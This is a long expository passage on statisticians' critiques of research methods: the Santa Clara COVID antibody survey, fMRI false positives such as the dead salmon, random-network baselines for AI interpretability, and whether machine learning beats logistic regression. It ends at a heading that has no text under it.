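Two of Ioannidis's Stanford colleagues, Eran Bendavid and Jay Bhattacharya, also suspected that the fatality rate was low. Before collecting their own data, they argued in an op-ed, *Is the Coronavirus as Deadly as They Say?*, that projected death tolls might be "orders of magnitude too high". They then led a survey of Santa Clara County, and Ioannidis was the 16th of 17 authors on the resulting paper.

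For *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) recruited residents through Facebook advertisements and took blood at three drive-through sites on 3 and 4 April. They tested it for antibodies, which usually remain after an infection has passed. Of 3,330 people, 50 tested positive, or 1.5%.

The team next reweighted the results to match the county by sex, ethnicity and postcode, which raised the figure to 2.8%. A few people accounted for much of that increase. Hispanic residents made up 26% of the county but only 8% of the sample, and about 13 of the 266 Hispanic participants tested positive. Reweighting by ethnicity alone counts each of those 13 about three times and raises the overall rate to about 2.3%.

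After correcting for errors in the test, the team estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had caught the virus. That meant 48,000 to 81,000 people, or 50 to 85 infections for every reported case. They expected about 100 deaths in the county by 22 April, allowing three weeks between infection and death. A hundred deaths among that many infections gives a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%. Estimates from places with large outbreaks had been 0.5% to 1%.

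### Correcting for false positives

An antibody test has two error rates. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of previously infected people whom it reports as positive. Its **specificity**, Sp, is the share of uninfected people whom it correctly reports as negative. If a share π of the population has had the virus, the share *p* who test positive consists of true positives and false ones:

*p* = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

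Solving for π gives the true prevalence:

π = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If the test's sensitivity is 80%, *p* is 1.5%, and specificity is 99.5%, the formula gives 0.010 / 0.795, or about 1.3%. If specificity is 98.5% instead, the numerator is 0.015 + 0.985 − 1, which is zero. A test with that specificity would produce about 50 false positives among 3,330 people who had never had the virus. If 20% of the sample had tested positive, the same change in specificity would have lowered the estimate only from 24.5% to 23.6%.

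The team had reason to think the specificity was 99.5%, because the test was correct for 399 of 401 samples known to be negative. But with so few samples, the 95% confidence interval ran from 98.3% to 99.9%, which includes 98.5%. In another trial, the test was correct for only 146 of 150 negative samples, or 97.3%. *10 on corona*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, includes a reader's calculation that this specificity would make the prevalence negative, which is impossible.

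Bendavid and colleagues applied their correction to the reweighted 2.8%, not the raw 1.5%, so their estimate stayed above zero. But once they allowed for parents and children who came together, the confidence interval for the 2.8% ran from 1.45% to 4.16%. That range just includes the 1.5% positive rate that a test with 98.5% specificity would produce in a county with no infections.

### What the data could support

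Gelman, the Columbia statistician who had criticised so much psychology research, worked on the problem with Carpenter. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (2020), they let the test's two error rates vary over every value that its earlier trials made plausible. Their 95% interval for the county's infection rate, without reweighting the sample, ran from 0 to 1.8%. Bennett and Steyvers (2020), in *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, also allowed for uncertainty about the test and estimated lower infection rates than the original study.

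Bendavid and colleagues posted a revision at the end of April. They had gathered 13 sets of negative samples, and the test had correctly come back negative for 3,308 of the 3,324 samples. The rate was again 99.5%, but its interval was only 99.2% to 99.7%, which would leave too few false positives to explain all 50 positive results. They kept their estimate that 2.8% of the county had been infected, widened its interval to 1.3% to 4.7%, and put the fatality rate at 0.17%. Without reweighting, their estimate was 1.2%, or 23,000 infections. The county's 94 deaths by 22 April would then imply a fatality rate of about 0.4%, so the lower rate depended on the reweighting.

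They calculated their narrower interval for specificity by assuming that false positives were equally likely in all 13 sets. But the test made no errors in one set of 1,102 samples and four in a set of 150. If the error rate were the same in every set, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,102 samples would be only about 1 in 200. The test's accuracy probably varied by type of sample or by laboratory, and nobody knew how accurate it had been in Santa Clara.

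When Gelman and Carpenter allowed the test's accuracy to vary between laboratories, their interval for the share of residents infected ran from 0 to 16%. The upper end was high because only three sets of samples measured the test's sensitivity, which left open the possibility that it missed nearly every infection. They narrowed the interval to between 0.1% and 2.1% by assuming that accuracy varies only modestly between laboratories. Statistical theory alone can't justify that assumption, because it is partly about how antibody tests behave. With 94 deaths among the county's 1.94 million people, the narrower interval implies a fatality rate between 0.2% and almost 5%.

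Gelman and Carpenter wrote that the Stanford team's figures were compatible with the data, but that "the data are also consistent with a near-zero infection rate". In *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, a column for the magazine *Chance*, Gelman added that the team's beliefs might be true even though their survey gave only weak evidence for them. Unlike Fisher on smoking, he criticized only the strength of the evidence.

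In their April revision, the Stanford team had already told earlier critics that the infection rate could hardly be zero, because the county had about 1,000 confirmed cases. That was true, and Gelman and Carpenter later wrote that nobody thought it was zero. The team's own tables contained a better answer. Of 60 people who had recently lost their sense of smell, about 13 tested positive. At a false positive rate of 1.5%, only about one of those 60 would test positive by mistake, so roughly a dozen of the results were very likely real. Finding this takes some knowledge of the disease, since loss of smell, unlike a runny nose, is a distinctive symptom of COVID-19. A dozen real infections would put the rate in the sample at about 0.4% or more, well above zero but far below 2.8%.

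### Who came to be tested?

People who had lost their sense of smell also had a good reason to volunteer for the survey. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2020) pointed out that ordinary COVID-19 tests were hard to get that spring, so people who suspected they had been ill were more likely to take part. If infected people were twice as likely to volunteer as everyone else, the estimated infection rate would nearly double and the estimated fatality rate would nearly halve. Reweighting by sex, ethnicity and postcode can't remove that bias, because it can occur within every group.

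In their revision, Bendavid and colleagues calculated that if people with a cough and fever were three times as common in the sample as they should have been, this would have added only two to four positive tests. But cough and fever are common in many illnesses and barely predicted who would test positive. If people who had lost their sense of smell were overrepresented to the same degree, they would have added about eight positive tests. Removing those eight would lower the unweighted estimate by about a quarter.

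Other biases could have had the opposite effect. The team thought their volunteers were unusually healthy and wealthy, and that essential workers might not have had time to drive to a test site. The survey also missed nursing homes. As with Kinsey's volunteers, nobody could calculate the size of the error from the sample. A random sample, which Ioannidis had asked for in March, would have avoided much of this bias, but not the false positives.

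### One virus, many fatality rates

Ioannidis next reviewed antibody surveys from around the world. In the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* that October, he reported a median infection fatality rate of 0.27% across 51 locations, or 0.23% after further corrections. For people under 70, the median was 0.05%. In another review, Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz and Lea Merone combined 24 estimates and arrived at 0.68%.

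The two reviews' findings are closer than they look from those numbers. Ioannidis gave each location equal weight, including places with few deaths, and in the hardest-hit places his corrected median was 0.57%. But he accepted surveys of blood donors and other groups who may not represent the public, so his review had some of the same weaknesses as the Santa Clara study.

A single fatality rate could not fit every population, because the risk of death rises steeply with age. Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the virus killed about 0.01% of infected people aged 25, 0.4% of those aged 55, 4.6% of those aged 75 and 15% of those aged 85. Suppose everyone infected in two towns is either 25 or 75. If 2% of those infected in the first town are 75, its overall rate is about 0.1%. If 10% are 75 in the second, its rate is nearly 0.5%. A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022 found a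 similar pattern before vaccines, with rates of about 0.06% at age 30, 1% at 60 and 20% at 90.

Ioannidis was right that the WHO's 3.4% figure greatly overstated the risk to an average infected person, and that the risk to the young was very low. But his lower estimates fit the United States poorly. By spring 2021, about 560,000 Americans had died of COVID-19. Science-Based Medicine, a blog by doctors critical of Ioannidis, calculated that the national fatality rate would have to be at least 0.17% even if every American had caught the virus. If only a third had, it would be about 0.5%.

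### Fewer than 40,000 deaths

Ioannidis's worst mistake was probably his "informed estimate", given on 9 April 2020, that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 Americans "this season". According to Science-Based Medicine, 21,993 had already died by then, 1,921 of them that day. At that pace the total would pass 40,000 in less than ten days. It passed 100,000 in late May, and *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* gives an eventual toll of more than a million.

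A low fatality rate could not have justified this forecast of 40,000 deaths. Even at a rate of 0.17%, that many deaths would mean about 24 million infections, or 7% of Americans. The epidemic would have had to stop there, and the Santa Clara survey gave no reason to expect that. Bendavid and colleagues themselves said that most of the county's residents had not yet been exposed to the virus.

Gelman brought up the forecast in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), after Ioannidis and two statisticians published an article attacking other people's epidemic models. He accepted that Ioannidis had based his estimate on limited data and that people can learn a lot in two months, but objected that the article listed errors, wrong assumptions and missing expertise in others' forecasts without mentioning Ioannidis's own. A later version of the article acknowledged that his forecasts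 had failed.

Other forecasters did badly too. Ioannidis and colleagues cite a model that predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of its reopening, when the actual number was 896. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models on the CDC's list predicted cases no better than assuming the numbers would stay the same. These failures support what Ioannidis had said in March about uncertainty, but that uncertainty was also a reason for him not to offer so low a number in April.

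### Who was the outsider?

Gelman complained in *Chance* that the Santa Clara team had carried out "essentially a statistics project" without involving any experts in statistics. This is a little unfair, because Ioannidis held a courtesy appointment in Stanford's statistics department. Still, the medical researchers were arguably the ones working outside their field, since they had taken on a difficult problem in survey statistics. Gelman was an outsider to medicine, but he could find the main error from the team's own numbers. The forecast of 40,000, by contrast, concerned the spread of an epidemic, which was much closer to Ioannidis's own field.

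The argument soon became personal. Salon's *Scientists feud over hyped Stanford coronavirus antibody study* (2020) quotes Gelman saying that the authors "owe us all an apology" for wasting people's time on a statistical error. Others attacked Ioannidis's politics and motives. BuzzFeed News reported that David Neeleman, the founder of the airline JetBlue and a critic of lockdowns, had helped pay for the study. An inquiry for Stanford by an outside law firm found no evidence that donors had influenced the study. Ioannidis was less opposed to lockdowns than some critics assumed. In written testimony to the US Senate (2020), he said that they had been justified at first but that prolonging them might cause many deaths.

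Shannon Brownlee and Jeanne Lenzer defended Ioannidis in *Scientific American*'s *The Ioannidis Affair* (2020). They had good reason to object to some of the abuse, but they also called the argument about false positives absurd because they said it meant nobody in the county had been infected. In a long correction, the magazine later said that the two writers had failed to disclose past collaborations with Ioannidis, and that the critics had never claimed there were no infections, only that the survey could not rule out that possibility.

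## What did statisticians find wrong in brain imaging, and does it apply to neural networks?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses changes in blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are active. By the 2000s psychologists were using it to study jealousy, altruism and grief. From 2009 on, statisticians and psychologists showed that common ways of analysing the scans could find activity where there was none. Some researchers now see similar mistakes in the study of artificial neural networks.

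### Sixty thousand tests per scan

A scanner divides the head into small boxes called voxels and measures each one every two or three seconds. The person in the scanner alternates between two activities, such as reading words and resting, and researchers test whether each voxel's measurements differ between the two activities. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, of which about 60,000 are in the brain, so a single comparison requires about 60,000 tests.

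Many researchers used to count a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001. With that threshold, even if reading had no effect anywhere in the brain, 60,000 × 0.001 = 60 voxels would still pass on average. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, and researchers also blur the images to reduce noise, so these false positives tend to form clumps that look like real activity. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a voxel would need a p-value below about 0.0000008. That keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole brain below 5%, but it also hides many real effects. Researchers have developed less strict corrections that account for the similarity of neighbouring voxels.

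In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead 18-inch salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. Without correcting for multiple comparisons, they found a cluster of active voxels in the fish's brain cavity and another in its spinal column at p < 0.001. Both clusters disappeared after correction, even when the researchers accepted a 25% chance of a false positive.

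Every major software package already included such corrections, but about a quarter of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* had not used one. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used one. The salmon paper, published in 2010, won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections. Bennett and his co-authors worked in psychology departments, but anyone who knew the threshold and the number of voxels could have made the same criticism, though they could not have used it to identify which published findings were false.

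### Choosing the voxels that agree

Other researchers were suspicious of the high correlations, some reaching 0.96, that social neuroscientists had reported between people's brain activity and their personality traits. Measurement error makes such figures implausible. A measure's reliability is its correlation with itself when repeated, and the expected correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and fMRI rarely has one above 0.7, so even a perfect link between brain and trait should give a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75.

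Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated their correlations between brain activity and a trait. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had compared the trait with every voxel, picked the voxels that matched it best, and reported the correlation in only those. This is circular, because the researchers used the same data to choose the voxels and to measure how well they matched.

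To show how much difference this makes, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments on pure noise, each with 10 people, one trait and 10,000 voxels. They kept the voxels whose positive correlation with the trait had a p-value below 0.01. With only 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass, and dozens of the 10,000 will do so by luck. The average of those voxels correlates almost perfectly with the trait, because averaging cancels most of the noise unrelated to the trait but keeps the accidental match. In the same way, they searched 3,315 stocks and found some whose prices over ten days had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

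Circular selection can also create false differences between groups. In one study, researchers chose a voxel in a brain region called the insula because its activity correlated with jealousy in men. They then reported a correlation of 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In another region, they chose a voxel whose activity correlated with jealousy in women, and the pattern reversed. Selecting voxels this way could have produced both results from random data.

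Vul and colleagues suggested choosing the voxels without looking at the trait, or using half of each person's scans to choose them and the other half to measure the correlation. Splitting the scans deals with scanner noise, but not with chance differences among the people who took part. If ten people's brains happen to differ in a way that matches their jealousy, the correlation will appear in both halves, so researchers also need to test new people.

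The paper had first circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and imaging researchers responded sharply. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that searching the whole brain for voxels that match a trait is a valid test, and that reporting the correlation in those voxels only describes what the test found. A link could therefore be real even if its size was exaggerated. Vul and colleagues agreed in principle, provided researchers had corrected properly for the number of voxels, but doubted that all of them had. They also pointed out, correctly, that nearly everyone reads a correlation of 0.88 as a measure of a link's strength.

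Nichols and Poline's *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations"* (2009) called the argument overstated and said imaging researchers already knew its main points. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) similarly described the mistake as ordinary selection bias, which is neither new nor unique to fMRI. But more than half of the surveyed papers had made this mistake, so researchers can't have been familiar enough with it.

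### When the correction is wrong

Thomas Nichols, a statistician who had spent his career on brain imaging, later found a fault in the corrections themselves. Most fMRI studies look for clusters of active voxels rather than single ones. Researchers choose a threshold, such as p < 0.01 for each voxel, and find clusters of neighbouring voxels that all pass it. The software then estimates how large a cluster could arise by chance and reports only clusters larger than that.

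Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this step on public scans of healthy people resting in the scanner. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, either testing one random group or comparing two groups. Because there was no task, they counted any cluster as a false positive. They ran 3 million such analyses, using the three most popular software packages and a permutation test.

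A sound method would find a false cluster somewhere in the brain in 5% of analyses. With the voxel threshold at 0.01, the packages found one in 50% or more. At 0.001 the rate was much lower, but still almost always above 5%. The software assumed that the similarity between voxels fades with distance along a bell curve, and at the same rate throughout the brain. In real scans it fades more slowly, so chance produces larger clusters than that assumption predicts. The permutation test avoids this assumption. To compare two groups, for example, it reshuffles people between them many times and records how large the clusters get. Its error rate was about right for comparing two groups, but not always for testing a single group.

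*Cluster failure* originally said that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, and many news stories repeated the number. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols wrote that he regretted the claim, because 40,000 was roughly the size of the whole fMRI literature. He estimated that 80% of those papers had original data, 59% of these corrected for multiple comparisons, 79% of these tested clusters, and 24% of these used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500 papers. By the same estimates, another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple comparisons at all. The journal at first refused to print a correction, on the grounds that it changed an interpretation and not a fact, but later agreed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 papers had used the worst setting.

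Even those papers are not necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better analysis. Some readers also took the error rate, which was as high as 70% in the worst cases, to mean that 70% of positives were false. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) explained that the rate is the chance of a study finding at least one false positive. If 100 studies each find nine real clusters and 70 of them also find one false cluster, only 70 of the 970 clusters, about 7%, are false.

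Karl Friston, who created one of the three packages, defended its methods in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017). He and Flandin argued that the theory behind the software was only ever an approximation for high thresholds, and that its failure at low ones was well known. They repeated some of the two-group analyses at a threshold of 0.001 and got acceptable error rates. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a weaker one of common practice. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* reports that 0.01 was the default in a rival package. Of the 270 studies in the survey that tested clusters, 53% had used a threshold looser than 0.001 or had not reported one.

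Critics also questioned whether resting brains are inactive. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that they had also split people doing a real task into two random groups and found the same error rates. Flandin and Friston objected more specifically that everyone in the resting scans had the same pretend task at the same moments, so any signal that rose and fell in step across people would look like a response to it. Eklund and colleagues gave each person different timings and still found too many false clusters. But they also discovered a signal that many people in one data set shared, near a large vein at the top of the brain. Cleaning up such signals fixed the permutation test's errors, but not those of the standard software they tried it with. Finding that problem required recognising a vein, so this part of the criticism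 depended on knowledge of the brain.

### Seventy teams and thousands of brains

Even with sound software, researchers have to make many choices. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that 70 teams had tested the same nine hypotheses on the same scans, and no two teams had analysed the scans in the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams found a significant effect. The teams' underlying brain maps were often similar, so much of the disagreement came from how each team decided what counted as a result.

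Small samples make it especially hard to link differences between brains to differences in behaviour. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues used data from about 50,000 people and found that the typical correlation between a brain measure and a trait was about 0.01, and the largest they could replicate was 0.16. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 780 people, even for a single test, but the median study in the survey of thresholds had 33. With 33 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant at 0.05. If the true correlation is 0.1, every significant result in the right direction will be more than three times the true value, even without circular selection. Studies that compare the same person doing two tasks often need far fewer people, because they don't depend on differences between individuals.

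### A dead salmon made of numbers

A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that control these calculations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned, often by studying its activations, the values each layer produces for a given input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many of their methods would also find something in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and is the equivalent of a dead fish in a brain scan.

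In a popular method called probing, researchers train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict something about a text from a network's activations. If the probe can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, they may conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment. In one of the paper's experiments, probes did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. But probes also work on versions of BERT with random weights. Probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 such versions. A random network still turns the word "awful" into a fairly consistent pattern, which a probe can learn to recognise.

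This comparison can easily be made into a statistical test. If *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1). With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which occurs only if the trained network scores higher than all of them. In BERT, probes for parts of speech passed this test only in the middle layers. In another model, Pythia-160m, probes for the location of places passed in the final layers, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer.

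### Finding features in random networks

Researchers have run similar checks on sparse autoencoders. A layer may represent many more concepts than it has values by giving each concept a pattern spread across many values. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the layer's activations by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary that it learns. Researchers call these patterns features, and have found some that respond to legal language or DNA sequences. To score a feature, researchers have one language model describe the text that activates it, then have a model use the description to predict where the feature is active.

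In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion weights and on versions with random weights. The features' interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. When the team fed a trained model random noise instead of consistent embeddings, the scores fell almost to chance. The scores therefore measured something real about the text, but not necessarily anything the network had learned.

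The features themselves did differ. In random networks, most responded to one word or a few, while in the later layers of trained networks they responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Their own results weaken the case for using high scores as evidence of learning, but they don't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing.

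In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead studied trained language models and fixed part of the autoencoder at, or close to, random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts in the model. However, the rest of each autoencoder could still learn, and the version with features kept close to random values was much less random than that description suggests. Its features could move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a feature could still have a learned part of size 0.6 pointing in any direction at right angles to the start.

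Their other experiment is more convincing because they knew which patterns the autoencoders should find. They built artificial activations from 3,200 patterns and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. When some patterns were much more common than others, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns. The rarest patterns appeared about three times in a million samples, which could explain why those were missed. But the same three types also recovered almost nothing when every pattern was equally common, while the fourth recovered 99.9%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well with the wrong dictionary, though real networks may not be organised like the artificial data.

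The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these values. In one test on Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. As with the 70 teams, the same data led to different results, but here the method was the same each time.

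### A brain that researchers can copy

The comparison with the salmon is misleading in one respect. The fish's brain contained no information about the photographs, so the active voxels were pure chance, and a correction for multiple comparisons removed them. A random network's activations do contain information about the text, so testing a probe on more sentences would only make its success more statistically significant. Researchers therefore have to compare the trained network with a stronger baseline than chance, and choosing one takes some knowledge of networks. Randomising every weight tests whether training added anything at all, while keeping the trained embeddings, as in the geography experiment, tests only what the later layers added.

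Researchers who study neural networks have great advantages over neuroscientists. Eklund and colleagues had to argue about whether resting brains were a fair stand-in for inactive ones, whereas anyone can randomise a copy of a network and know that it has learned nothing. Researchers can also record every activation exactly, rather than infer activity from blood flow, and rerun the network on as many texts as they like. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that they treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against alternatives such as a random or partly trained network.

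More data will not help if several explanations fit equally well. Suppose a network has an input that is either 0 or 1, and two parts, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. One researcher switches off B, finds that the network still works, and concludes that A does the job. Another switches off A and concludes that B does. Both explanations predict every output correctly, however many inputs the researchers try. But if they set the input to 0 and force A to be 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the claim that only B matters. Forcing B to be 1 instead contradicts the claim that only A matters.

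Anyone with access to a large neural network's weights can intervene in it with a precision that neuroscientists can rarely achieve in a living human brain. But the network may have thousands of overlapping pathways, some of which take over when a researcher switches others off, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will tell them apart.

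## Were statisticians right about machine learning?

Many statisticians distrusted neural networks and other prediction algorithms, and one of the sharpest attacks on that distrust came from another statistician, Leo Breiman. His paper *Statistical Modeling* (2001) described two cultures of data analysis. People in the first assume a model of how nature produced the data, such as a straight line plus random noise, and estimate the numbers in it. People in the second treat nature as a black box and look for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, which he thought had led them to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions.

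### The case for the black box

Breiman had spent 13 years as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in chemicals from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. Trained chemists could work out a compound's structure from its spectrum, but there were too few of them. The usual statistical methods worked poorly because spectra vary in length. Breiman built a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and used what chemists knew about chlorine to write 1,500 candidate questions. The tree was 95% accurate. He described the method to a prominent statistician, whose first question was what the model for the data was.

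Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a model describe the model, and hold for nature only if the model resembles it. Standard tests of fit often fail to show when it doesn't. When he simulated curved data with seven predictors, the tests didn't reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Several models may also fit the same data equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and many of the resulting equations predict almost equally well but imply that different predictors matter. He therefore wanted to judge models by their predictions on held-out data. By that standard, his own random forests, which take a majority vote of many decision trees, did very well. On one set of printed letters, a forest had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 12.4% for a single tree.

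The journal published replies from two eminent statisticians, David Cox and Bradley Efron. Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be best for tasks like short-term flood forecasting, where the future resembles the data. But people often want predictions about different conditions, such as how many cancers Americans would avoid if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Held-out data cannot test such a prediction because they reflect current X-ray use. Efron thought the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning the new ones.

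### Efron's second opinion

Nineteen years later, Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me" but argued that prediction is easier than describing nature. If we estimate the true average from 25 measurements that follow a bell curve, their median has 57% more squared error than their mean. If we instead predict a 26th measurement, the median has only 2% more, because most of the error comes from that measurement's own variation. An inefficient method can therefore predict almost as well as the best one.

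Efron's main example was a study of 102 men, about half with prostate cancer, that measured the activity of 6,033 genes. He trained a random forest on 51 of the men, and it misclassified one of the other 51. He then deleted all 348 genes that the forest had used and trained another, which misclassified none. Because so many genes carried a little information, a list of the "important" ones meant very little.

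Efron had divided the men at random. When he instead trained the forest on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on those with the highest, it made 12 mistakes, or 24%. He suspected that the researchers had recruited the men in that order and that their procedures had changed slightly along the way. A random split hides such changes because both halves contain men from every period. The forest's 2% error rate was a valid estimate for men from the same study, but a doctor would have to use the forest on later patients. This is a version of Cox's objection, though here the algorithm's users may not know that conditions have changed.

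### An illusion of progress?

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, had already made a similar argument about how to compare algorithms. He took ten data sets at random and compared the best published result on each with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s. The old method achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common class.

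Measuring methods by their share of the possible improvement over guessing favours the old method, linear discriminant analysis. On one data set, guessing was wrong 76% of the time, linear discriminant analysis 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. Linear discriminant analysis achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing, but made about six times as many mistakes. For a post office sorting letters, the number of mistakes matters more.

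Hand's better argument was that the small extra gains may not last. He trained a decision tree and a linear discriminant analysis on a British bank's personal loan records, using customers from among the first 5,000. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would not have known which of the first 5,000 customers had repaid until about then. By the time it could have built the tree, much of the tree's advantage would have gone.

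Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that methods can be overhyped and still represent important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances and said he doubted only that they were as large in practice as people claimed. His criticism challenges the comparisons used to support those claims, and is more modest than the title of his original paper suggests.

### Logistic regression in medicine

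Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 medical studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning. Most measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

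In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning did better, by a margin equivalent to an AUC of about 0.81 versus 0.75. In the 145 at low risk, the average difference was zero. Many of the flawed studies had leaked data by using all of it, including the test cases, to choose variables or settings, so the statisticians' suspicion was sound in this respect.

The review's title claims more than its evidence supports. If logistic regression scores 0.75, the 95% confidence interval for the low-risk comparisons is consistent with an average machine learning score anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. The review also left out images and signals, and half the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer. Of the 26 studies that used neural networks, 22 used networks with only one hidden layer, so the review provides little evidence about deep learning. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression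 in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025) calls machine learning clearly superior for medical images and text, but inconsistent on tables of patient data.

Some newer medical studies still find no difference between machine learning and logistic regression. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, logistic regression and three methods based on decision trees performed almost identically. This is probably because the risk of high blood pressure rises fairly smoothly with age and weight, leaving few other patterns for a flexible method to detect.

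### Networks that have already seen millions of tables

A new kind of neural network, the tabular foundation model, has weakened the case for older methods on tables too. Developers train it on many tables, most of them simulated. It can then use a table of past cases to predict new ones without further training. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data, the same kind of problem as Hand's. Two of these networks, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. In an experiment where 15% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.78 and logistic regression had 0.72.

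TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on all 14 data sets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right overall. This error doesn't matter to a bank that only ranks applicants, but a bank deciding how much money to hold against losses would need to correct the predictions first. Baesens and colleagues used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, so their results don't show whether the networks would keep their lead as customers change.

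Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested whether such networks give patients the right probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. Ebrahim simulated the patients, and therefore knew each one's true risk, and checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme or too cautious. By that measure, each of three networks was about as well calibrated as a refined form of logistic regression in 36 or 37 of 48 main scenarios. The networks were clearly better in only four, all with 200 patients of whom about six had the outcome.

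But those scenarios had only eight predictors. The networks had clearly smaller calibration errors in 25% to 38% of 1,000 randomly drawn designs, and clearly larger ones in none. They helped most when there were few patients and many predictors. On real data, every model was badly wrong when the outcome was much more or less common among the new patients than in its training data. Hand's warning about changing populations therefore applies to the newest methods too, although correcting the predictions with data from 500 local patients removed most of the error.

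### More parameters than observations

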